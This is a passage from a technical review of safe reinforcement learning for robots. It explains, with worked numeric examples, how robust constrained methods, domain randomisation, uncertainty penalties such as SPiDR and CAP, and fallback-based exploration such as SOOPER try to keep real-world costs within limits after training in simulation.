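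RCPO did better in experiments than this bound suggests. Sun and colleagues require a useful quantity to stay above a threshold, which is the same problem as keeping a cost below a limit, with the signs reversed. They compared RCPO with a constrained method that ignores model error and a robust method that ignores the constraint. Only RCPO met the constraint in a gambling problem with a threshold of 2.5 and in Frozen-Lake, a slippery grid, with a threshold of 0.7. All three methods met it in a third small problem. On a continuous task with random noise added, RCPO met the constraint and earned much more reward than two non-robust methods.

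The epigraph method of Kitamura and colleagues writes the reward as a cost to minimise and turns it into another constraint. The algorithm sets a target for this cost and searches for a policy that meets both the target and the safety limits in the worst case. If it finds one, it tries a stricter target, and otherwise a looser one. During each search, each policy update reduces only the largest current violation, so the algorithm never adds conflicting gradients together.

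They originally claimed that this method finds a policy within ε of the best after roughly 1/ε⁴ worst-case evaluations. An erratum withdraws that result because the proof assumed that the inner search could not get stuck in a poor local optimum. In the 2026 paper, Kitamura and colleagues give a counterexample with three states and only two possible dynamics. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 that no small change improves, although another policy has a cost of 0.1. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) had also constructed a problem with a poor local optimum.

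The 2026 paper also proves that deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraints of a robust CMDP is NP-hard, even with rectangular sets. The proof uses many cost limits. With a single limit and the usual rectangular sets, one can decide this efficiently by finding the policy with the lowest worst-case cost and checking whether that cost is within the limit. The hard part is then finding the highest-reward policy that meets the limit.

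Despite losing its guarantee, the epigraph method quickly found policies for small random problems that met their five constraints, based on results averaged over ten random seeds. It did so both with five possible dynamics and with a KL uncertainty set. A Lagrangian method failed to meet the constraints with the KL set, and a version of it that averaged its successive policies failed with the five dynamics.

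Ma and colleagues also avoid the Lagrangian with rectified robust policy optimisation (RRPO). If the policy violates a constraint by more than a set tolerance, the algorithm tries to reduce that violation. If the policy meets the constraints but its reward has fallen below the best so far, the algorithm tries to raise the reward. Otherwise, it saves the policy and raises the reward target.

After T updates, the expected shortfall in worst-case reward is of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest total variation distance between any two dynamics in the set. The theorem also allows the cost to exceed its limit by an amount that includes a similar term in c. More training does not remove this term, so the final policy may exceed the limit even if the real dynamics are in the set. Ma and colleagues added the term in c after a public discussion of their manuscript on OpenReview revealed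 an error in an earlier proof. An engineer could compensate by training with a stricter limit, but the short form of the theorem does not give the constant needed to choose that limit.

Ma and colleagues compared RRPO with CRPO, a similar algorithm without robustness. On a small grid with a cost limit of 0.2, CRPO learned the shortest path, which is risky if the floor is slippery, while RRPO learned a longer, safer one. In Mountain Car, where a small car climbs a hill, each step above a speed of 0.06 incurred a cost of 1. When they raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO incurred much less cost than CRPO. On a simulated running robot with an energy limit, a robust method without constraints ran best but exceeded the limit. Within the limit, RRPO outperformed a robust Lagrangian method.

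None of these three algorithms has a bound on how much simulated data it needs unless we make further assumptions about how it evaluates policies. Ganguly and Ghosh provide such a bound for robust constrained value iteration (RCVI). RCVI adds the remaining cost allowance to the state, so a policy can respond to the cost it has already incurred. It then works backwards from the last step, solving a small optimisation problem for each combination of state and remaining allowance.

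The number of simulator samples the method needs grows as |S||A|H⁵/ε², where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in a run, and ε is the permitted error in both reward and constraint. For 100 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and a permitted error of 1, this is ten trillion samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The guarantee also compares RCVI's reward only with that of policies that stay within the limit in every run the adversary could produce, not just on average. In the slip example with a total variation set, the adversary can cause a slip at the first step. No policy can then stay within a limit of 5 over 100 steps, so there are no policies to compare RCVI with. The guarantee is more useful for hazards that a policy can avoid completely, such as a staircase it never approaches.

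### Cheaper approximations

A less demanding approach assigns probabilities to the possible dynamics and plans for an unfavourable part of the distribution. Queeney and Benosman (2023) do this in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RAMU, applies a coherent risk measure, a function that gives bad outcomes extra weight. One such measure averages the worst 20% of outcomes.

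RAMU applies the risk measure inside the Bellman equation, at every state and action. Suppose ten equally likely simulators describe the slipping robot. Nine have a slip probability of 0.0005 and one has 0.002. At each step, the worst 20% consists of the slippery simulator and one of the others, with an average slip probability of 0.00125:

| What the Bellman equation uses | Slip probability | Cost return |
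|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten simulators | 0.00065 | 6.0 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 0.00125 | 11.0 |
| Worst simulator | 0.002 | 16.5 |

The calculation only requires sampling the simulators and sorting their predicted costs, with no separate search for the worst dynamics. It is still robust planning, because every coherent risk measure equals a worst case over some set of reweighted distributions. Averaging the worst 20% is equivalent to choosing the worst reweighting in which each simulator's probability can grow by up to five times, which here raises the slippery simulator's share from 10% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues describe such methods as relaxations that avoid the full worst-case problem. They also protect less than full worst-case planning does. If the real slip probability is 0.002, a policy planned for a cost of 11.0 has a real cost of 16.5.

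*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SBSRL; Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still plans for the worst case, but only over a finite sample of dynamics. The method fits a probabilistic model to the available data, draws M complete versions of the dynamics from it, and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter cost limit in each one. Checking a policy therefore takes M sets of simulated runs. The initial model can come from a simulator, with a bound B on how far it may be from reality.

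The safety argument requires at least one sampled version to be close to the real dynamics everywhere. If that version satisfies the tightened limit, the real machine should satisfy the original one. To get a version within ζ of reality with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is the permitted chance of failure, it is enough to draw

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−D(½B² + φ(ζ)))),

where D is the number of state variables and φ(ζ) measures how rarely a random function from the model stays within ζ of zero. The formula grows very quickly with D. If ½B² + φ(ζ) equals 3, then 99% confidence requires 91 samples for one state variable and about 49 trillion for ten.

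Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. For larger problems they use an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. The members of an ensemble can make the same mistake, as Singh found for a learned robot simulator. Satisfying the limit in all of them is then weak evidence that the real cost will stay within it. The theory also assumes that some starting policy is already safe, with a margin, for every version of the dynamics allowed by B. No such policy exists in the slip example with the total variation set.

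### Is the caution excessive?

A rectangular adversary can combine errors that could never occur together. Suppose a robot crosses tiles and then carpet. If its rubber feet are worn, the robot has a 1% chance of slipping and falling on the tiles and no chance of falling on the carpet. If its feet are new, they grip too well, so the robot has a 1% chance of tripping and falling on the carpet and no chance of falling on the tiles. Either way, the risk of a fall is 1%. But a rectangular adversary can give the robot worn feet on the tiles and new feet on the carpet, which raises the risk to almost 2%. If the limit is 1.5%, planning against this adversary would reject the policy, even though its real risk is 1% with either pair of feet.

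One remedy is to shrink the uncertainty set. Reducing its total variation radius from 0.0015 to 0.0005 lowers the worst-case cost of the policy that never slips in simulation from 12.93 to 4.72, which is within the limit. This only helps if the real slip probability is no higher than 0.0005. If it is 0.002, the policy's real cost is 16.53, which exceeds the limit even though the worst-case cost computed with the smaller radius does not.

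Narrowly missing the real dynamics is less serious, because the Lobel–Parr bound limits the extra cost when they lie within a total variation distance η of some member of the set. At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.00001, the real cost return exceeds the limit by at most 0.1. The radius therefore doesn't have to be exact, but its error must be a small fraction of 1−γ, which is 0.01 here.

Real data can justify a smaller set. About 5,600 consecutive steps without a slip, or just under two minutes at 50 steps a second, would show with 95% confidence that the slip probability is below 0.00053, assuming every step carries the same independent risk. But a robot with a slip probability of 0.0005, which is low enough to be safe, would get through that many steps without slipping only about 6% of the time. A real robot also has many states and actions, and the dangerous ones are the hardest to sample.

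Models such as the one in SBSRL need less data because they assume that similar states and actions have similar outcomes. A recording from one posture therefore also narrows the set of plausible dynamics for nearby postures. The guarantee depends on that assumption and on the value of B. If the real floor changes abruptly from dry to icy, a model that assumes smooth changes may assign high confidence to a set that excludes the real dynamics.

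Non-rectangular sets address the problem with the robot's feet because they can require the same feet on both surfaces. Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, confirm that replacing such a set with a rectangular one can only make the worst-case estimate more pessimistic. They also derive bounds, valid for any uncertainty set, on a fixed policy's worst-case reward. Their method examines a sample of possible futures and assumes the lowest or highest possible reward for the rest. Computing the bounds still requires a search over the dynamics in the set.

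Less restrictive forms of rectangularity offer a compromise. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state but jointly for all actions in that state. An r-rectangular set builds every transition from a small number of shared factors, so one physical change can affect many states at once. This fits the robot's feet well, but *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard for general r-rectangular sets, contrary to earlier claims. It also identifies a case in which these sets are equivalent to (s, a)-rectangular sets with extra states.

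A finite list of complete simulators is the simplest non-rectangular set. Evaluating a policy on it is easy: run the policy in each simulator and take the highest cost. Kitamura and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that finding a policy close to the best for the whole list is NP-hard, even without a cost limit. An engineer can therefore train a policy by any convenient method and still measure its worst-case cost over the list, but that measurement does not cover a floor that none of the simulators contains.

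## Can randomised simulators and penalties for uncertainty keep the real cost within its limit?

Domain randomisation also uses a list of simulators, but it replaces the worst case with an average. At the start of each simulated run, the program draws new physical parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients and motor strengths, and a single policy has to cope with all of them. Write ξ for the parameters and p̂_ξ for the dynamics they produce. With a cost limit, the problem becomes

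maximise the average over ξ of R(π, p̂_ξ), subject to the average over ξ of C(π, p̂_ξ) ≤ d.

Training on randomised simulators doesn't require computing an adversary, and thousands of simulators can run in parallel, so engineers can keep their training programs almost unchanged. According to As and colleagues, this simplicity is why the method became the standard tool for moving policies from simulators to robots.

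The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces visual randomisation to 2017, when a detector trained only on synthetic images, with random textures, lighting and camera positions, located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Randomising the dynamics proved harder. In 2018, researchers working on a four-legged robot found that it was not enough by itself. They first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomised only what was still uncertain.

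Someone also has to decide how widely to vary each parameter. *Physical AI* (2026) describes an automatic method that widens each range once the policy performs well enough within the current one. OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand that handled a real Rubik's Cube.

In a small experiment with no cost limit, *GzDRL* (2026) trained two policies to balance a pendulum on a flying quadrotor. One trained with fixed parameters, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times that changed every ten episodes by up to 10% in either direction. Over 1,000 simulated test episodes with random parameters, the policy trained with randomisation earned 46% more reward, although it had earned slightly less in training.

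### What an average can hide

Suppose a policy has a cost return of 2 in nine simulators and 30 in a tenth. The average is 4.8, which is within a limit of 5.

A single robot keeps the same physical parameters from run to run. If it resembles the tenth simulator, its expected cost return is 30 on every run, six times the limit. The average would make sense for a large fleet of robots that differed as the simulators do, if only the total harm mattered.

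Training can also raise the cost in one simulator while keeping the average within the limit. With nine simulators at 2, the tenth can reach 32 before the average exceeds the limit. If risky behaviour in the tenth simulator earns more reward, training favours policies that push its cost towards 32.

Averaging only the worst 20% of the simulators, as in the RAMU example, gives a cost of 16, which would rule out the policy. EPOpt (2017) similarly trains on the worst part of the distribution, but to improve reward rather than to limit cost. Applying the limit to each simulator separately gives the robust CMDP again.

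None of this helps if all the simulators make the same mistake. In the earlier example from As and colleagues, a policy chooses one action and then stays forever in either a costly state or a cost-free one. The full version has two actions, and every simulator in it is identical, so averaging plays no part in what goes wrong. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 50.49, the cost returns are:

| Action | In every simulator | In reality |
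|---|---|---|
| First (earns more reward) | 50.49 | 51.48 |
| Second | 49.50 | 50.49 |

Only the second action is safe in reality, but the first meets the cost limit in every simulator and earns more reward. Domain randomisation would therefore select the first, however it weights the simulators, and so would a method that planned for the worst simulator on the list.

Making the simulators more varied may not help either. In a simulated race-car task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still exceeded its cost limit. The training simulators left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which no throttle setting can reproduce.

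### Turning a bound into a penalty

Another approach is to keep the simulators and raise the cost wherever they may be wrong. This follows from the weighted bound given earlier,

C(π, p) ≤ C(π, p̂) + γ/(1−γ)² × E over (s, a) from μ̂ of δ(s, a),

where δ(s, a) is the total variation distance between the real and simulated next states, and μ̂ is the simulated occupancy measure. The simulated cost return is also an average over μ̂, multiplied by 1/(1−γ). The two terms therefore combine into one:

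C(π, p) ≤ 1/(1−γ) × E over (s, a) from μ̂ of [ c(s, a) + γδ(s, a)/(1−γ) ].

The right-hand side is an ordinary simulated cost return with an extra cost of γδ(s, a)/(1−γ) at each step. This extra cost is the uncertainty penalty, which accounts for the worst consequences of the simulator's error at that step.

In the slip example, γ = 0.99 and the simulator misplaces 0.0015 of the probability in the safe state, so the penalty there is 0.99 × 0.0015/0.01 = 0.1485 per step. The penalty is zero in the unsafe state, where the simulator is accurate. The policy spends 95.3% of its discounted time in the safe state, so the penalty adds 100 × 0.953 × 0.1485 = 14.15 to the simulated cost return. This raises the total from 4.72 to 18.87, which is above the real cost return of 16.53. With a limit of 5, the policy would pass on its simulated cost alone, but the penalty correctly rules it out.

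The inequality holds for every policy, so if a policy's penalised cost is within the limit, its real cost is too, even if training chose that policy because it performed better in the simulator than it would in reality. Model exploitation can push the real cost over the limit only where the penalty is too small.

Because the penalty depends on the state, training can also reduce it by steering the policy towards states where the simulator is more accurate. Suppose a robot can walk on tiles or gravel. Its simulated cost return is 2 on either surface, but gravel earns more reward. At each step, the simulator misplaces 0.0002 of the probability on tiles and 0.001 on gravel. The penalised cost is 3.98 on tiles and 11.9 on gravel, so with a limit of 5 the robot can spend about 13% of its discounted time on gravel. Assuming the larger error everywhere would add 9.9 to the cost of every policy,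 and none would meet the limit.

The same argument works with Wasserstein distance. If the real cost-to-go changes by at most L per unit of distance, a penalty of γL × W(s, a) is enough. In the slip example this is 0.124 per step, which brings the penalised cost to exactly 16.53. The penalty used by As and colleagues includes a further factor of 1/(1−γ). When costs add up over a run, as they do here, this factor makes the penalty 100 times larger than necessary at γ = 0.99. Their guarantee still holds, because a larger penalty only adds to the safety margin.

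Since δ, W and L all depend on the unknown real dynamics, practical methods have to estimate the penalty.

### Counting how often the data cover a state

Researchers had already used uncertainty penalties to help robots avoid collisions, and MOPO had derived one for rewards. In 2021, Ma and colleagues extended the theory to problems with a cost limit, for many kinds of cost function and model. Their method, conservative and adaptive penalty (CAP), uses a simulator learned from real transitions and keeps collecting more real transitions during training.

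For problems with few states and actions, CAP estimates the simulator's error by counting. If the data contain n(s, a) transitions from a state-action pair, then with probability at least 1−α the total variation error is at most

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8n(s, a)) × ln(4|S||A|/α) )

for all pairs at once, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Using u in place of δ in the penalty guarantees, with the same probability, that every policy within the penalised limit is safe in reality. To cover all K policies that training tries along the way, one replaces α by α/K. This costs little, because α appears only inside a logarithm.

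The problem is the amount of data required. For 64 states, four actions and α = 0.05, the formula gives u ≈ √(79.4/n). At γ = 0.99, the penalty can add as much as 9,900 × u to the cost return. Keeping this maximum below 1 requires nearly eight billion visits to every state-action pair.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be so large that no policy meets the limit. In practice they use κ/√n, which still shrinks as data accumulate, and let a simple controller choose the weight κ. After each round of training, the policy runs in the real environment, and the controller updates

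κ ← max(0, κ + α′ × (measured real cost − d)),

where α′ sets the size of the adjustment. If the real cost is above the limit, the penalty grows. If there is room to spare, it shrinks.

Ma and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with 30 rounds of training on each. Without a penalty, an average of ten of the 30 policies broke the limit. A fixed κ of 0.1 reduced this to 0.7 but lowered the average reward from 0.50 to 0.45. With the controller, the reward was 0.49 and they counted no violations, although their appendix suggests that the first policy may sometimes have broken the limit.

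For larger problems, CAP replaces the counts with the uncertainty that an ensemble of neural networks predicts, and the guarantee no longer applies. One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a limit of 152 on its total speed cost:

| Penalty weight κ | Reward | Final cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 |
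| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 |
| Set by the controller | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |

A penalty ten times too small failed to keep the robot safe, while at κ = 10, which was ten times too large, the robot never learned to run.

The controller finds a reasonable weight automatically, but it increases the penalty only after the real cost has exceeded the limit. In a racing game where the car was never supposed to skid, CAP broke the limit in 93 of about 200 episodes, and its final policy still skidded occasionally. The "real" environment in all these tests was another simulator, where violations do no harm, but on a real robot the first violation might break the robot.

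### Penalising disagreement between simulators

As and colleagues wanted a policy to be safe the first time it runs on a real machine, which rules out CAP's controller. Their method, SPiDR (short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization"), computes the penalty entirely in simulation:

1. Draw many sets of physical parameters, as in ordinary domain randomisation, and run the policy in the resulting simulators.
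2. At each step, give the current state and action to n further simulators with different parameters, and record the next state that each one predicts.
3. Compute the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, such as a joint angle or a speed, and add the variances together. Call the sum v(s, a).
4. Replace the cost c(s, a) with c(s, a) + λv(s, a), where λ is a fixed weight.
5. Train the policy on the penalised cost with any method for solving CMDPs.

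Suppose four simulators predict that a car's next speed will be 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 m/s, and agree on everything else. The variance is 0.005. With λ = 45, a value that As and colleagues used on their race car, the penalty for that step is 0.225.

Only steps 2 to 4 differ from ordinary domain randomisation, and each extra simulator computes a single step instead of a whole run. The penalty also addresses the problem of the nine simulators and the tenth. Wherever the tenth simulator predicts different next states from the others, the variance rises, and the policy receives a larger penalty for going there.

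In tests on three simulated robots, As and colleagues varied the number of extra simulators, n, from 1 to 128. A single simulator gives no disagreement to penalise, so with n = 1 SPiDR reduces to ordinary domain randomisation. From n = 8 upwards, the policies stayed within the limit on all three robots. Going beyond 8 had little effect on reward, and up to n = 32 training took only slightly longer than without the penalty. A variance estimated from eight samples is often wrong by half, but the cost return adds up many such estimates, so much of the error cancels.

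### Tests on two robots and six simulated tasks

The hardware tests used the race car and the four-legged Unitree Go1 on which domain randomisation had exceeded its cost limits. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. Each collision added a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, and each step outside the arena added a cost of 1. The Go1 had to follow changing speed commands without moving its joints too far. Each policy was trained only in simulation, then tested five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

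SPiDR met the cost limit on both machines. On the car, it also earned more reward than domain randomisation, because its cautious policy drove more slowly and did not overshoot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from the simulator to the robot. When As and colleagues repeated the Go1 test with a different learning algorithm, again only SPiDR met the limit on the robot.

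They also ran RAMU, the robust method that plans for an unfavourable part of the distribution at each step. On the Go1, it followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. RAMU trained in a single simulator, as its official version does, and SPiDR trained in many, so these trials don't cleanly compare penalties with robust planning. As and colleagues suggest that RAMU might transfer better with domain randomisation.

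The small number of trials limits what these results can show. A policy that falls in a quarter of its runs would still complete ten trials without falling about 6% of the time.

The simulated tests allowed more repetition and covered six tasks: four from a standard set of simulated robots, one steering a point-shaped robot around hazards, and one using the race car. Each method was trained in one group of simulators and tested in another. SPiDR met the limit in all six tasks, whereas domain randomisation and training in a single simulator both exceeded it in all six. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the four standard robots, but only SPiDR was safe on the race car.

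SPiDR also worked for a policy that took only camera images of a pole on a cart as input. The penalty used the simulator's exact state, which the policy never received. This is possible because the penalty is used only during training.

A simpler alternative is to train without a penalty but with a stricter limit. As and colleagues tried this on the real race car, with limits of 7.5 and 0 in simulation. Costs fell, but the car still exceeded its real limit, partly because the training algorithm could not find a policy with zero cost even in the simulator. A stricter limit also applies the same caution everywhere, including in states where the simulator is accurate.

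### What the guarantee requires

The theorem behind SPiDR says that a policy within the penalised limit is safe in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch requires. SPiDR cannot measure the true mismatch, so it measures how much the simulators disagree with each other. As and colleagues connect the two with a second theorem. With high probability, the largest Wasserstein distance between reality and any of the simulators, at a given state and action, is at most

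k₁v(s, a) + k₂ε + √(k₃/n) + k₄/n.

Here ε bounds how far, in KL divergence, reality and each simulator are from the average of all the simulators, and k₁ to k₄ do not depend on v (apart from a logarithm of n). The last two terms shrink as n grows, but the second does not, because it represents mismatch that comparing simulators cannot reveal.

A penalty of λv can still cover this second term if λ is large enough and v never falls below some positive minimum, as As and colleagues assume. But the right λ depends on ε, which is unknown before deployment. The assumption also fails when simulators without randomness happen to agree, because v is then zero and no λ can make the penalty positive.

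The earlier machine with a single number, x, as its state shows how this can happen. Its real next state is 1.1x + a + 0.01, where a is the action. Suppose every simulator leaves out the 0.01, and they differ only in the factor that multiplies x, which ranges from 1.05 to 1.15. At x = 1 their predictions spread over a range of 0.1, so the penalty is substantial. At x = 0 they all predict the same next state, so the penalty is zero, even though every prediction is 0.01 too low. Training then steers the machine towards x = 0.

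Even a small shared error can add up over many steps. By the exact formula for the cost gap, an error that raises the expected future cost by 0.05 at every step adds 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 to the real cost return at γ = 0.99. The ensemble in the learned simulator of the ANYmal D robot had a related weakness.

Two more assumptions are doubtful for the robots in the tests. The first is that ε is finite, but the KL divergence is infinite if a next state that can really occur is impossible in every simulator. The second is that the future cost changes smoothly with the state, but the Go1's cost jumps at the joint threshold and the car's jumps when it touches an obstacle.

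Variance is also an imperfect substitute for distance. If the simulators' predictions are half as far apart, the distance halves but the variance falls to a quarter, so the penalty shrinks too fast where disagreement is small. Changing the units of one state component, say from radians to degrees, changes how much it contributes to the variance. And if the simulators are random, v includes that randomness, so the policy is penalised even for randomness that every simulator models perfectly.

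### Why it worked on the race car anyway

The race-car task most directly tests what happens when all the training simulators omit the same effect. They used a simplified model that ignored the interaction between tyres and ground. The simulated test used a more detailed model with tyre forces, and the hardware test used a real car. By the argument above, the penalty contains no direct information about tyre forces, yet SPiDR stayed within the limit in both tests.

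The other simulated tasks have a milder version of the same problem. For a walker, the training simulators varied motor strength but kept torso length fixed, and the test changed the torso length. For a four-legged robot, friction was the same in every training simulator and up to 0.95 lower in the test. Disagreement among simulators that differed in one parameter was enough to protect the policy against an error in another.

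A likely explanation is that many simulator errors matter in the same states and for the same actions. As and colleagues found that the disagreement for a pole balancing on a cart grew with the force of the action. For any nonzero force, the disagreement was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small difference decides which way it falls. A penalty on disagreement therefore discourages forceful actions and unstable states. A car that drives gently also depends less on how its tyres grip, so the penalty helped even though it did not model tyres.

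That tendency is useful but does not always hold. Suppose the simulators leave out the dry friction that makes a joint stick until the motor pushes hard enough. If they differ in motor strength, they would disagree most about forceful movements, so the penalty would push the policy towards gentle ones, where the missing friction matters most.

After training, As and colleagues also checked whether the penalty was large enough. In all six simulated tasks, the average penalty exceeded the difference between training cost and test cost, though only barely for the humanoid. This supports the method on those tasks, but the check is weaker than the theorem's condition because it compares totals for trained policies. A penalty can be large enough in total and still be too small in the states that a different policy would visit.

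### Choosing the weight

The weight λ has to account for everything the penalty cannot measure, including how fast the future cost changes with the state and how much mismatch the simulators share. To choose λ, As and colleagues first record the typical size of v in simulation, then pick a range of weights that makes λv roughly as large as the ordinary cost. Finally, they start on the real machine with the largest weight and lower it until the real cost is close to the limit.

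If the first weight is large enough, the first deployment is safe, and real data serve only to recover some reward. Whether it is large enough depends on the engineer's judgement of how good the simulator is. The weights that worked also differed widely. A weight of 0.6 was safe across all the motor ranges tried on a simulated balancing task, while the weights for the race car were between 45 and 65. A weight that works on one machine is a poor guide to the right weight for another, partly because v depends on the units of the state.

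The last stage also deliberately removes the safety margin. With only five or ten trials, the measured cost is uncertain, and a policy whose measured cost is at the limit may well have a true cost above it. An engineer who cares more about the limit than about reward could stop lowering λ earlier.

### Tests by other researchers

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, compared SPiDR with a method of their own on two simulated tasks. One was PointGoal2, the task with the point-shaped robot that As and colleagues had also used. In the other, an automated car had to follow traffic smoothly. The average costs in the test simulators were:

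| Task | Cost limit | Training in one simulator | Domain randomisation | SPiDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 10 | 29.6 | 35.9 | 11.2 |
| Driving | 20 | 31.0 | 21.6 | 18.5 |

SPiDR's cost on PointGoal2 was less than a third of domain randomisation's, but still slightly above the limit. It also earned about half as much reward, and Han and Feng observed that the robot sometimes avoided costs by stopping. On the driving task, SPiDR met the limit but again earned less reward than domain randomisation.

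Earlier, As and colleagues reported that SPiDR met the limit on PointGoal2, but with a much smaller mismatch, since their test robots were at most 5% heavier than the one in training. Han and Feng trained with masses from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value and tested with masses up to twice normal. They point out that wide ranges can make SPiDR too cautious to learn well, because the simulators then differ almost everywhere. Narrow ranges keep the penalty manageable but are more likely to exclude the real values.

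In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) ran SPiDR on three other simulated tasks: running under a speed limit, steering around hazards and crossing a slippery grid. They deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on all three tasks but earned less reward than their own method.

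They achieved this by tuning SPiDR's penalty separately for each target environment. The results therefore show that a suitable penalty weight exists for each task, but not that an engineer could have found it without access to the target environment. Tangri and Calliess also note that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and its assumed set of simulators. It does not certify a particular trained policy for the particular machine that will run it.

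## How can real experience correct a simulator-trained policy without breaking the limit?

Data from the real machine could show whether SPiDR's penalties are large enough, or whether a robust method's uncertainty set contains the real dynamics. But correcting a simulator's most dangerous mistakes requires data from the states where it makes them, and those states may be unsafe to visit. Tangri and Calliess point out that a policy that explores on the real machine has to reach harmful states to learn to avoid them.

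More simulated testing is a poor substitute for real experience. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compares three policies for a robot arm in four matched settings, with 30 simulated runs and 30 real ones for each policy in each setting. Success rates in simulation and reality were strongly correlated (r = 0.91), but rates of safety violations were not (r = 0.09), even though the same kinds of accidents happened in both, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer.

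A robot can gather useful real data without having an accident. If nearby states behave alike, it can learn something about a wet patch of floor by walking slowly along the edge. It can then go a little further where the results suggest this is safe, as long as something can bring it back before it breaks the limit.

### Handing over to a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a policy that is safe but too cautious. Their method, SOOPER, lets a second policy look for more reward and returns control to the cautious one, the fallback policy, before the cost can reach the limit:

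1. Train the fallback policy in simulation with a pessimistic method, such as SPiDR.
2. Fit a model of the real dynamics that includes an estimate of its own uncertainty. In practice this is an ensemble of neural networks, and their disagreement serves as the estimate.
3. During each real run, keep a running total of the discounted cost so far.
4. Whenever the main policy proposes an action, forecast the cost of taking it once and following the fallback policy from then on. Add a penalty for the model's uncertainty at every step of the forecast.
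5. If the running total plus the discounted forecast is below the limit, take the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the run.
6. After the run, refit the model with the new data and retrain the main policy inside it.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the cost limit is 5. After 50 steps, a robot has a running total of 2. The main policy proposes a fast turn that costs 0.5 immediately, and then a second one:

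| Step | Running total | Weight, 0.99ᵗ | Forecast cost | Penalty | Running total plus weighted forecast and penalty | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.00 | 0.605 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.42 | Main policy |
| 51 | 2.30 | 0.599 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 5.30 | Fallback policy |

Without the penalty, the second turn would have passed the check with a total of 4.64.

The fallback policy can take over at step 51 without breaking the limit because the check at step 50 already included the cost of its actions. Of the 4.0 forecast at step 50, 0.5 was for the first turn and 3.5 was for the fallback policy's actions afterwards. The total after the handover is therefore 2.30 + 0.605 × 3.5 = 4.42, averaged over the possible next states. Every approved action leaves enough of the cost allowance for the fallback policy to finish the run, so the same argument applies at each later step.

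### How the main policy learns

The main policy can behave dangerously inside the learned model without causing real harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the fallback policy would take over, and the main policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback policy would earn from there. The main policy therefore learns to avoid a handover whenever it can earn more by staying in control. When Wendl and colleagues removed this early termination, the main policy kept incurring high costs on two tasks.

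Training also rewards the robot for visiting states where the model is uncertain. This sends the robot to the edge of what the check allows, where new data help most. As data accumulate, the uncertainty falls, the penalties shrink and more actions pass the check.

The same bonus would be reckless without the check, because uncertain states are also where the model is most likely to underestimate the cost.

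### What the guarantee requires

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost return stays within the limit in every run, including the first. They also prove that the total reward lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of runs, so the average loss per run approaches zero.

Both results need a fallback policy that is already safe under every dynamics in the initial uncertainty set, and that set must include the real dynamics. SOOPER can make a cautious policy less cautious, but it cannot make an unsafe policy safe. In the slip example, the policy that looks safe in the simulator has a real cost return of 16.53, so switching to it would not bring the cost below 5.

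The theorem also assumes that the real dynamics stay within the model's stated uncertainty throughout, and that the dynamics, reward and cost all change smoothly with the state and action. It sets the penalty weight in proportion to γ/(1−γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99. The weight is also inversely proportional to the robot's random noise, so a nearly deterministic robot would need a very large penalty.

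In the implementation, the engineer chooses the weight, and the uncertainty estimates come from the ensemble. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable on their tasks. But in the learned simulator that Singh audited, the ensemble's disagreement was far too small. A fallback forecast based on such estimates would trigger the handover too late.

Discounting weakens the check late in a run. With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, the largest possible discounted cost from step 299 onwards is just under 5. At 50 steps a second, a robot reaches that step after about six seconds. If it has incurred no cost by then, it could fall and never get up, and its discounted total would still be within a limit of 5. Only the uncertainty penalty might still block the action that causes the fall.

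### Tests under changed dynamics

Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies with SPiDR in one set of simulators and continued learning in others with different dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. Each of the three comparison methods exceeded the limit on at least one task, including SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy. The measured costs were undiscounted, so late failures counted in full.

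SOOPER was also tested under conditions that the theory does not cover. Random disturbances of up to an eighth of the full action range did not push the cost over the limit, although the theorem assumes a different kind of noise. On a task with a point-shaped robot, SOOPER stayed safe and reached similar final performance with three fallback policies that differed in caution.

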